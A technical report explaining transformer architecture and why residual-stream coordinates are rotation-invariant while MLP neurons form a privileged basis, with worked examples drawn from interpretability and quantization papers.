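# Transformer residual streams and the move from neurons to linear directions

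## Neurons, directions and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a long list of numbers for each one, and revises those numbers layer by layer to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer such networks, have to decide early on what to look for in these lists. When a model represents that a noun is plural or that a passage is in French, a single number might rise and fall with that fact, or the fact might be represented only by a pattern across many numbers.

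Some properties of text are tracked by a single neuron, others by several together. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia language models for neurons that track particular properties of text. For French they found a single neuron, with high activation on French tokens and low activation on almost everything else. When they held its activation at zero in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, the prediction error rose by 8 percent on French and barely changed on other text. In a model a hundred times larger, fixing the activation of one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2 percent. The neuron also responds to French names outside French text, so "French" may not be quite the right label, and a rare second trigger is very hard to rule out. No single neuron picked out the phrase "social security" across a large body of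 text, but the sum of three neurons' activations did so almost perfectly, although each of the three also responds to many unrelated phrases.

### Vectors, bases and rotations

The lists are vectors. Researchers call them activation vectors, or activations, because they change with the input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training. Two entries are enough to show why the question about French is slippery. Take the vector $p = (3, 4)$: three steps along a horizontal axis, four along a vertical one. Those axes are a choice. A *basis* is the set of coordinate axes in which one writes a vector's entries, and another basis, tilted against the first, consists of

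$$u_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad u_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6).$$

To find the entries of $p$ in the tilted basis, take its *dot product* with each new axis, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up:

$$p \cdot u_1 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, \qquad p \cdot u_2 = -2.4 + 2.4 = 0.$$

The arrow itself hasn't changed, but its coordinates are now $(5, 0)$. Suppose a model adds $p$ to its activations when a noun is plural. "Plural" is then a pattern across two numbers in the first basis but a single number in the second, which leaves the other number free for something else.

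The dot product also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If one vector has length one, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it, so it shows how much of a given direction an activation contains. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) counts a direction as present in a vector when their dot product is well above zero. Most of what a transformer does to a vector consists of dot products, since multiplying a vector by a matrix means taking its dot product with every row.

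The matrix whose rows are the two new axes is a *rotation*, which turns every vector by the same angle and preserves lengths and dot products. With $s = (2, 1)$, the dot product $p \cdot s$ is 10. After the rotation the two vectors are $(5, 0)$ and $(2, -1)$, and their dot product is still 10. Rotating all the vectors together therefore doesn't change the result of a computation that uses only dot products. But the axes do matter for an *elementwise nonlinearity*, a curved function that acts on each entry separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. That function changes $s$ only in the second basis, where one of its entries is negative. So whether it makes sense to ask "one number or many?" about a vector depends on what the model does with that vector next.

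### Through one transformer block

The first step is the *embedding*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own column in a matrix $W_E$, and the model looks up that column to get a starting vector for each position in the text. This vector begins the *residual stream*, the running vector, one per token position, to which every later layer adds its output. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, lightly adapted, block $i$ computes

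$$x^{(i)} = x^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the term "residual stream" and described layers as reading from it and writing to it. Reading means multiplying the stream by a matrix; writing means multiplying by another matrix and adding the product back in. Since layers only ever add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until some later layer writes its negative.

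An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. From the stream at each position it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over the current and earlier positions. (In practice models also divide the scores by a constant first.) The head then averages the values with those weights and maps the average back to the size of the stream:

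$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the result vector and $h(x)_i$ is the head's output. The vectors inside a head are short, often 64 or 128 entries. A layer has several heads that run in parallel, and the attention output $a$ is the sum of their outputs. Softmax is the only nonlinear function applied in a head, and it acts on the scores between positions, not on the entries of the query, key, value or result vectors.

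The *MLP* works on each position separately. Leaving out constant terms,

$$m(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x).$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ maps the stream to a longer hidden vector, typically four times as long, $\sigma$ acts on each hidden entry, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps back down. In older models $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which is $\max(0, z)$, or GELU, a smooth relative of it. One coordinate of the hidden vector, after $\sigma$ and before $W_{\text{out}}$, is an *MLP neuron*. The formula splits up neuron by neuron:

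$$m(x) = \sum_n \sigma(w_{\text{in},n} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out},n}.$$

Each neuron in an MLP layer has a read vector and a write vector. It takes the dot product of the residual stream with the read vector, applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$, and adds the write vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. In a standard transformer, the MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters.

Many recent models use a *gated MLP* instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out several versions, of which SwiGLU has become the common one:

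$$m(x) = W_{\text{out}} \big( \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\, x) \big), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. SwiGLU has three matrices where the plain MLP has two, so Shazeer cut the hidden vector from 3,072 entries to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU still predicted held-out text better than ReLU, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 against 1.677. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close variant with GELU in place of Swish.

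In a gated layer, a neuron is still one coordinate of the hidden vector, but it has two reading vectors, and its activation is the product of the gate's value and the second vector's dot product with the input. A ReLU neuron can only add its writing vector to the stream, while a gated neuron can also subtract it when the gate is open and the second dot product is strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze found that in many gated neurons the two reading vectors are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking.

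Between the stream and each layer sits a *normalization* step, which keeps the numbers at a workable size. The layer receives a normalized copy, and the stream itself goes on unchanged. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, the subject of *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), skips the subtraction:

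$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

The learned scales $\gamma$ act on individual coordinates, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can multiply them into the next weight matrix. The same goes for LayerNorm's subtraction and its constant. The remaining step divides every entry by the same number, which changes the vector's length but not its direction.

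The *unembedding* follows the last block. Its matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the final (normalized) stream vector. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Where one model keeps "plural"

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces how information about whether a subject is singular or plural passes through most of these parts in Pythia-1B, a 16-block model with plain MLPs. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. At the position of "keys", ten MLP neurons, out of some 98,000 in the twelve layers studied, have high activations when the noun is plural. Their activations for singular nouns are about the same as for words that aren't nouns. One attention head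 in the third block from the end carries the information to the last position, where eight more neurons adjust the odds of the two verb forms. These components are only part of the model's mechanism. A second head also carries some of the signal, and Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand.

Inside the head, plural appears to be a direction. The value vectors have 256 entries, and Yao and colleagues trained a search over all directions in that space instead of testing the entries one at a time. Replacing the head's entire output with its average removed 67 percent of the model's preference for the right verb. Doing the same along just one direction removed 71 percent, and doing it to the other 255 dimensions removed nothing. They had earlier found a single direction for number in the model's wider activations, though it seemed to shift from layer to layer as MLPs added more information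 about number to the stream. In this one model, plural is represented by a handful of individual entries in the MLP layers and by a direction elsewhere, so there is little reason to expect the same kind of representation in every vector.

### Fixing the vocabulary

A *direction* is a unit vector in activation space. Its strength in an activation is the dot product of the two vectors. Each coordinate axis is a direction, so studying single coordinates is a special case of studying directions.

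People use "neuron" loosely. Yao and colleagues give Pythia-1B "a hidden size of 2048 neurons", meaning the entries of its residual stream, and list the 8,192 hidden entries of each MLP separately. Arora and colleagues also speak of a neuron basis for both the residual stream and MLP activations. Elhage and colleagues had already remarked in 2021 that it makes little sense to look at the "neurons" of the stream, since rotating it, along with the matrices around it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly keeps the word for the axes of a *privileged basis*, a basis where the architecture encourages features to align with the axes. From here on, this report uses "neuron" only for MLP neurons and calls the entries of the stream residual coordinates.

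A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being plural or being in French. The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* discusses three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper leans towards the third, which it describes as slightly circular. The third definition also depends on neurons, which is awkward when the dispute is over whether neurons are the right units. The looser definition at the start of this paragraph leaves open how the model represents a feature.

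A unit is *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated features. In the standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the smallest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron whose activation rises for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". One explanation for such neurons is *superposition*, in which a model stores more features than there are dimensions, as directions that are not orthogonal. But a pattern across several neurons does not prove superposition, because a model could represent a living female soccer player with three neurons that each have a clear meaning, one for "living", one for "female" and one for "soccer".

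*Zoom In* defined features as directions but mostly studied individual neurons. That was a natural choice for the vision network it examined, because the network applied ReLU separately to each entry of every layer's output. A transformer applies no such function to its residual stream, so researchers who moved from vision to language had to ask whether the stream's coordinates could be units of analysis at all.

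## The 2021 argument that residual coordinates are arbitrary

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues argued that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because one can rotate the stream without changing the model's behavior. They treated this as a basic consequence of the stream's linear structure and didn't write out a proof. The proof is short, and its steps show where the freedom to rotate comes from and what limits it.

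### Rotating the whole stream

Leave normalization aside for a moment. Take a trained transformer and choose an invertible matrix $R$ (one whose effect another matrix, $R^{-1}$, undoes) with one row and one column per entry of the stream. Any rotation will do. Now build a second model out of the first. Every matrix that writes to the stream gets $R$ on its left:

$$W_E \to R\,W_E, \qquad W_O \to R\,W_O, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to R\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

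Every matrix that reads from the stream gets $R^{-1}$ on its right:

$$W_{Q} \to W_{Q}R^{-1}, \quad W_{K} \to W_{K}R^{-1}, \quad W_{V} \to W_{V}R^{-1}, \quad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}, \quad W_U \to W_U R^{-1}.$$

(In a gated MLP, $W_{\text{gate}}$ is a reading matrix too. If a layer adds a constant vector to the stream, multiply that by $R$ as well.)

Follow a token through the second model. Its embedding is $Rx$ where the first model had $x$. A head in the first block computes the query $W_Q R^{-1} R x = W_Q x$, which is the old query, and the same cancellation gives the old keys and values. So the attention weights and the result vector $r$ are the old ones too. The head then writes $R\,W_O\,r$, which is $R$ times its old output. With all the heads added up, the stream becomes

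$$Rx + Ra = R(x + a).$$

The MLP computes $W_{\text{in}} R^{-1} R (x + a) = W_{\text{in}}(x + a)$, so every neuron has its original activation. The MLP then writes $Rm$ to the stream instead of $m$. After each later block, the stream is again $R$ times what it was in the first model. The unembedding gives $W_U R^{-1} R x = W_U x$, the original logits. The two models therefore make identical predictions on every input, even though a coordinate of the stream may have different values in each.

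This works because layers add their outputs to the stream. The identity $Rx + Ra = R(x+a)$ holds for any matrix $R$, but it wouldn't help if the architecture applied a function like ReLU to the stream between layers. A completely linear stream is unusual, and Elhage and colleagues noted that even ResNets, the most similar architecture in wide use, apply nonlinear functions to theirs. The additions also require the whole model to use the same $R$. If one layer wrote in different coordinates from the rest, the sum would combine numbers that refer to different directions.

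Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, stated the invariance as a theorem and used it to shrink models. They rotated the stream so that its first coordinates followed the directions in which the activations varied most, then deleted the last coordinates. This removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and kept 99 percent of its performance on test tasks. They had first tried deleting the columns or rows with the smallest norm, without any rotation. After just a few columns, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from between 3 and 28 in the intact models into the thousands. They also wanted a different rotation for each block, which the theorem doesn't allow, so they inserted an extra matrix into the path around each block to convert from one set of coordinates to the next.

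### What normalization allows

So far $R$ could be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some coordinates and shrinks others. But in practice transformers normalize the stream before each layer reads it, and stretching before normalization generally gives a different result from stretching after it.

Suppose the normalization step divides a vector by its length, which is what RMSNorm does, up to a constant, before it applies its learned scales. Let $R$ double the first coordinate. The vector $(3, 0)$ normalizes to $(1, 0)$. In the second model it is $(6, 0)$, which also normalizes to $(1, 0)$, and when the next layer applies $R^{-1}$ it gets $(0.5, 0)$, half of what it should be. For $(0, 4)$ there's no error at all. Because the error depends on the input, no fixed change to the weights can correct it. If $R$ preserves lengths, on the other hand, then

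$$\frac{Rx}{\lVert Rx \rVert} = R\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert},$$

and the cancellation goes through as before. The matrices that preserve all lengths are the rotations and reflections, also known as orthogonal matrices. The proofs in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) make the same move: they use general invertible matrices for models without normalization and only orthogonal ones for models with it. (Multiplying the whole stream by one constant is harmless as well, since normalization divides it out again.)

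The learned scales and LayerNorm's subtraction do depend on the axes, but both can move into the neighboring weights before one rotates anything. The scales are a diagonal matrix, and the next reading matrix becomes $W_{\text{in}}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, which turns $(3, 4)$ into $(-0.5, 0.5)$, is a matrix too:

$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

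where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector whose entries are all ones. Ashkboos and colleagues multiply $M$ into the embedding and into every other matrix that writes to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero and LayerNorm has nothing left to subtract. What remains is RMSNorm, and the model, which still computes the same function, is free to rotate.

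The rewriting has to come before the rotation. *KroQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing diffusion models, reports tests of several kinds of normalization under a random rotation without the rewriting. Rotating the input and then undoing the rotation on the output changed RMSNorm's result by at most 0.0000017, which is rounding error, but changed LayerNorm's by as much as 0.92. So LayerNorm as it stands does treat one direction differently, the all-ones direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This hardly helps with interpreting single coordinates, though, because the all-ones direction has an equal component along every coordinate, and LayerNorm deletes whatever a model stores in that direction before any layer can read it.

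In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated the residual stream of a trained model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 entries. They had trained it with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate. The rotations tended to raise the loss slightly, but the changes were tiny next to the baseline of about 3.02 and smaller than the differences between models trained from different random starting points. The algebraic argument therefore holds despite the finite precision of computer arithmetic, which some researchers had suspected of favoring the standard coordinates.

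### Inside an attention head

The short vectors inside a head have a freedom of their own, separate from the stream's. Take any invertible matrix $S$ of the head's size and replace $W_V$ by $S W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O S^{-1}$. Each value vector becomes $S v_j$. The head averages the values over positions, and since the attention weights are plain numbers, $S$ comes out of the sum:

$$r'_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, S v_j = S r_i, \qquad W_O S^{-1} S r_i = W_O r_i.$$

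The result vector has changed, but the output is the same. A standard head has no normalization between the values and the output matrix, so the change can stretch the vector as well as rotate it.

Queries and keys meet only in their dot product. If the queries are rotated by a matrix $T$, the keys need the same rotation. For a general invertible $T$ the keys need the inverse transpose:

$$(Tq_i)^{\top}(T^{-\top}k_j) = q_i^{\top}\, T^{\top} T^{-\top} k_j = q_i^{\top} k_j.$$

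For instance, doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves all the scores unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore preferred to describe a head by the products $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, in which $S$ and $T$ cancel.

Each head can have its own $S$ and $T$, independent of the other heads and of the stream's $R$. In many newer models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so they must also share $S$ and $T$. Van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *FPTQuant*, use this freedom for quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Rounding works badly when a few entries are far larger than the rest, so they look for changes of coordinates that even out the sizes and then merge them into the weights. On the value side they can merge any invertible matrix, which adds no computation when the model runs.

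### Rotary position encoding

Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so models need some way to bring in position. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this leaves all the freedom inside a head intact, since it only shifts the head's input. Rotary encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use, works differently. It takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every plane turns at its own speed. In the dot product only the difference between the two angles counts, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are:

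$$\text{score}_{ij} = q_i^{\top}\, P_{j-i}\, k_j,$$

where $P_{j-i}$ is the matrix that turns each plane by the angle for distance $j-i$.

Rotary encoding puts the matrix $P$ between $q$ and $k$, so $T$ cancels only if it commutes with $P$ at every distance. A $T$ that swapped a fast plane with a slow one would fail, because the numbers from the slow plane would then rotate at the wrong speed. $T$ can therefore only rotate and rescale within each plane. For a head with 128 entries, an unrestricted $T$ has $128^2 = 16{,}384$ free parameters, but rotary encoding leaves only 128, one angle and one scale for each of the 64 planes. Tran and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional weights, the only freedoms in an attention layer are this choice of $T$, the free choice of $S$, and the order of the heads.

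The rotary step does not affect the values. *WUSH-KV* (2026) changes the coordinates of both keys and values before compressing them. The change to the values can be folded into the weights, but the change to the keys comes after the rotary step and mixes the planes that step rotates, so the model has to apply it to each key and query as it runs.

The scaling that remains can change the angles between keys. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), Yao, Li and Liu discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to the cosine of the angle between them. KeyDiff can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. It may still work well in practice, and they don't dispute that it does. But the angles can't explain what the head computes, because the same computation is compatible with other angles.

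Van Breugel and colleagues point out that even rotations within a plane change the attention scores if a model normalizes its queries and keys just before the rotary step, with a learned scale for each coordinate. Qwen3 models normalize at this point. The 2021 claim about queries and keys was right for the models in that paper but needs amending for many current ones, though the claims about values and the stream do not.

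### Why rotation fails at the MLP's neurons

The hidden vector of an MLP also sits between two matrices. The same change of coordinates would put a rotation $R$ after $W_{\text{in}}$ and its inverse before $W_{\text{out}}$. Because $\sigma$ is applied between them, the two cancel only if $\sigma(Rz) = R\,\sigma(z)$.

For permutations, which only reorder the coordinates, this is true. It makes no difference whether one swaps two entries before or after applying the same function to each of them. For other rotations it is generally false. Take $z = (1, -1)$, ReLU, and a counterclockwise turn of 45 degrees:

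$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(Rz) = \text{ReLU}(1.41,\ 0) = (1.41,\ 0),$$

$$R\,\text{ReLU}(z) = R\,(1,\ 0) = (0.71,\ 0.71).$$

No matrix applied after the ReLU can compensate for rotating the input first, because the information ReLU discards depends on the axes. Without the rotation, ReLU maps both $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -2)$ to $(1, 0)$, since it sets the negative second entry to zero. With the rotation, the two vectors become $(1.41, 0)$ and $(2.12, -0.71)$, and ReLU gives $(1.41, 0)$ and $(2.12, 0)$. No function can map the single output $(1, 0)$ to both of these.

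*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) works out exactly which changes of coordinates before various nonlinearities can be matched by a change of coordinates after them, where the two matrices may differ. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only permutations qualify. For ReLU, one can also rescale each coordinate by a positive number, since $\max(0, 2z) = 2\max(0, z)$. For GELU, according to *Relative Representations* (2024), the allowed changes are at most reordering and rescaling. An MLP neuron's position in the list is therefore arbitrary, and with ReLU so is the size of its activation, but mixing it with other neurons doesn't give an equivalent model.

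Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small five-layer image classifier. They transformed the inputs to one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the rest for another 50 epochs to see how much of the lost accuracy it could recover. It recovered much more of it after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

In a gated MLP, the entry-by-entry product also fixes the axes, and it would do so even without a curved function. With $z$ as above, $z \odot z = (1, 1)$, which the 45-degree turn sends to $(0, 1.41)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0) \odot (1.41, 0) = (2, 0)$. Engineers face the same constraint. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that a model can rotate the hidden vector after the nonlinearity and compensate in $W_{\text{out}}$, but that the weights can't fully absorb the rotation, although they can for attention values. The model has to perform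 at least part of it as an extra step. At this point, van Breugel and colleagues could merge only a separate scale for each neuron without adding computation.

### The paper's own classification

Elhage and colleagues sorted the vectors in a transformer by whether they have a privileged basis. A vector has one if something in the architecture, such as ReLU, makes features more likely to align with the axes.

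| Vector | What one coordinate stands for | Privileged basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | An entry in the vocabulary | Yes |
| Attention pattern | A position in the text | Yes |
| MLP activations | A neuron | Yes |
| Logits | An entry in the vocabulary | Yes |
| Residual stream | Nothing fixed by the architecture | No |
| Queries, keys, values, results | Nothing fixed by the architecture | No |
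| Outputs of heads and MLPs | Nothing fixed by the architecture | No |

The paper's main text mentions only the first three as privileged, and the logits appear in its appendix. "Tokens" here means vectors with one slot per vocabulary entry, with a one in the current token's slot and zeros elsewhere.

The table lists tokens, logits, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis, so the summary people sometimes give, "only MLP neurons have a privileged basis", isn't quite accurate. Tokens and logits are the model's input and output, and their coordinates have a meaning before any interpretation. The coordinates of an attention pattern are positions in the text, which show where a head gets its information but not what that information is. Among the vectors inside the layers that could carry a feature like "plural" or "French", only MLP activations are on the list. Elhage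 and colleagues added that vectors without a privileged basis can still be studied, and pointed to work on word embeddings that doesn't assume one.

### Virtual weights

If the coordinates of the stream are arbitrary, it helps to look at quantities that don't depend on them. The 2021 paper's main candidate is the *virtual weight*. When an early layer writes with $W_{\text{out}}^{1}$ and a later one reads with $W_{\text{in}}^{2}$, the product

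$$W_{\text{in}}^{2}\, W_{\text{out}}^{1}$$

gives the strength of the direct connection between them, as if the stream weren't there. Its entries are dot products between the read vectors of the later neurons and the write vectors of the earlier ones. After a change of coordinates the product is $W_{\text{in}}^{2} R^{-1} R\, W_{\text{out}}^{1}$, which is the same matrix.

Take a stream with two coordinates. Two early neurons have the write vectors $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$, and a later neuron has the read vector $(1, 2)$. The virtual weights are 5 and 10. It looks as though each early neuron had a coordinate to itself. Now rotate the stream with

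$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The write vectors become $(3, -4)$ and $(4, 3)$, and the read vector becomes $(2.2, 0.4)$. Each early neuron now writes to both coordinates instead of just one. The virtual weights are still $6.6 - 1.6 = 5$ and $8.8 + 1.2 = 10$, and the model behaves exactly as before.

The same multiplication works for other pairs of components. $W_{\text{in}} W_E$ shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary excites each neuron through the stream, and $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ shows how each neuron raises or lowers the logits. In real models, normalization scales each of these connections by an amount that varies with the input. A virtual weight also covers only the direct route, not what the layers in between may do with the same information.

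Angles are in principle less robust than virtual weights, because rotations preserve them but stretching a coordinate can change them. For example, the write vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate turns them into $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. Normalization rules out such stretches for the stream, so it is reasonable to talk about angles there. Elhage and colleagues reported that some MLP neurons have write vectors pointing almost opposite to their read vectors, and took this as a hint that these neurons delete information from the stream.

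Virtual weights also show that directions in the stream differ from one another, even though the stream has no privileged basis. An MLP neuron responds to the stream only through its read vector (or, in a gated MLP, its two read vectors). If the stream is rotated, the read vector rotates with it. So every neuron picks out a direction in the stream, whatever the coordinates, and so does every row of the unembedding. There are far more of these directions than coordinates. By the 2021 paper's count, the first half of a 50-layer model contains about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the second half contains as many again. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied out the weights of the components that communicate through the stream, instead of treating the stream as the basic object of study.

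### From symmetry to features

In the 2021 argument, "arbitrary" means that the architecture does not favor any particular set of coordinates. The proof is about a family of models that compute the same function, and the architecture alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Plain gradient descent has the same symmetry as the model, so rotating the starting weights rotates the entire training run. For attention heads, this remains true with momentum, according to *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026). The Adam optimizer, however, rescales the update to each weight separately, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect that this is why a few residual coordinates take on extreme values. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found the axes of 12 trained models to be only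 partly arbitrary.

How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. Yao, Li and Liu argue that if a quantity changes when one rewrites the weights without changing the model's function, it is a property of those particular weights and not of the function. The value of the 500th residual coordinate is such a quantity. They accept the objection that training produces one specific set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the trained model, but add that anyone who wants to generalize from such a fact should first check that it holds across random seeds and training runs. That seems fair. Someone who only needs to monitor a single model could use a coordinate that happens to track something, even if the same information would be elsewhere after another training run.

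The symmetry rules out the axes, but it doesn't show that features must be directions. Suppose a model stored the day of the week as one of seven points on a circle, in some plane within the stream. Rotating the stream and adjusting the later layers' weights to match would rotate the circle too, and the predictions would stay the same, so the argument is as compatible with circles as with straight lines. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues treat linearity, the idea that features correspond to directions, as a hypothesis that needs its own support.

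In the MLP, the failure of the symmetry shows that the axes are special, but it doesn't by itself show that features line up with them. The learned scales for queries and keys in some models also make single coordinates special, and it isn't obvious why aligning a feature with one of those would help. ReLU provides a plausible incentive, because if a feature has a neuron to itself, ReLU can cut off weak, spurious activity in that feature without affecting the others. If two features are spread over the same two neurons, cutting off one neuron affects both. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) compared three sets of axes in trained networks: random ones, the standard ones, and those that the activation function singles out. The representations lined up only with the last set.

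Godfrey and colleagues found evidence in image models that the incentive affects interpretability. They counted how many units of a ResNet-50 matched a recognizable visual concept, then rotated the coordinates and counted again. In the ordinary network, which applies ReLU to its residual output, rotation reduced the number. In a version modified to remove that ReLU, and in ConvNeXt, which has no ReLU there, single coordinates were no more interpretable than mixtures of them. A transformer's residual stream resembles the networks without the ReLU, while its MLP activations resemble the ordinary ResNet-50.

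But *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that this incentive doesn't guarantee that features will align with neurons. It treats a privileged basis as only the minimum needed for the question of whether a neuron is interpretable to make sense. If every feature in a ReLU network had its own neuron, and networks trained from different starting points learned the same features, reordering and rescaling neurons would be enough to translate between two such networks. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. With only reordering and rescaling at the joint, the combined network lost surprisingly little accuracy, less than about 10 percent at most layers. Accuracy was clearly higher when the joint could also mix neurons.

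## What the argument conceded about MLP layers

If MLP neurons are the only individual coordinates that the architecture favors inside the layers, the obvious next step is to interpret them. Elhage and colleagues had tried this before they published in 2021 but made little progress, which they called "a major weakness of our work". They therefore studied transformers with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention. GPT-3 already had 96 blocks, each with both attention and an MLP layer.

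### Multiplying through the stream

Without MLPs, one can write a small transformer as a sum of paths from the input tokens to the logits. In a one-layer model, a token's embedding either goes straight to the unembedding or passes through an attention head on the way. Ignoring normalization, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j,$$

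where $t_j$ is the vocabulary-length vector that marks token $j$. This is the virtual-weight idea applied to a whole model. Each matrix product begins and ends at the vocabulary, so the stream's coordinates drop out.

Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, and a person can read any single one. The first table mostly records which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For each head, one table shows which earlier tokens it attends to and another shows which next tokens it makes more likely. Elhage and colleagues used these tables to explain some of the models' mistakes. A head that raises the odds of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the odds of "keep … in bay", because its two tables can't represent a three-way combination. In two-layer models, the researchers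 found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

An MLP layer blocks this method. The same expansion gives the input to each neuron's nonlinearity, but GELU sits between $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, so the two matrices don't multiply into a single table. Going further requires knowing what each neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the clearest path "would require individually interpretable neurons, which we've had limited success finding".

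Elhage and colleagues had expected neurons to be easier to interpret, partly because of the activation function. An MLP layer also has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, and information can bypass the neurons by staying in the stream, so there should be less need for features to share neurons. In practice, they found it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about attention heads. The exception was a group of neurons about 5 percent of the way through the model, around the fifth block of a model as deep as GPT-3, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Because MLPs hold two thirds of the parameters and many attention heads interact with them, they estimated that less than a third of a model could be understood without understanding its MLPs.

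### The residual stream as a bottleneck

Besides lacking a privileged basis, the stream is hard to study directly because it is crowded. Elhage and colleagues call an activation vector a *bottleneck* if it has fewer dimensions than the vectors on either side of it. At layer 25 of their 50-layer example, neurons in the first half can pass information to those in the second only through the stream, which has a hundredth as many dimensions as there are neurons on either side. A head's value vector is also a bottleneck, since its few entries are all that the head can carry from one position to another. In their 2021 paper, they suggested that layers communicate through the stream "in superposition", and they expected bottleneck vectors to be unusually hard to interpret.

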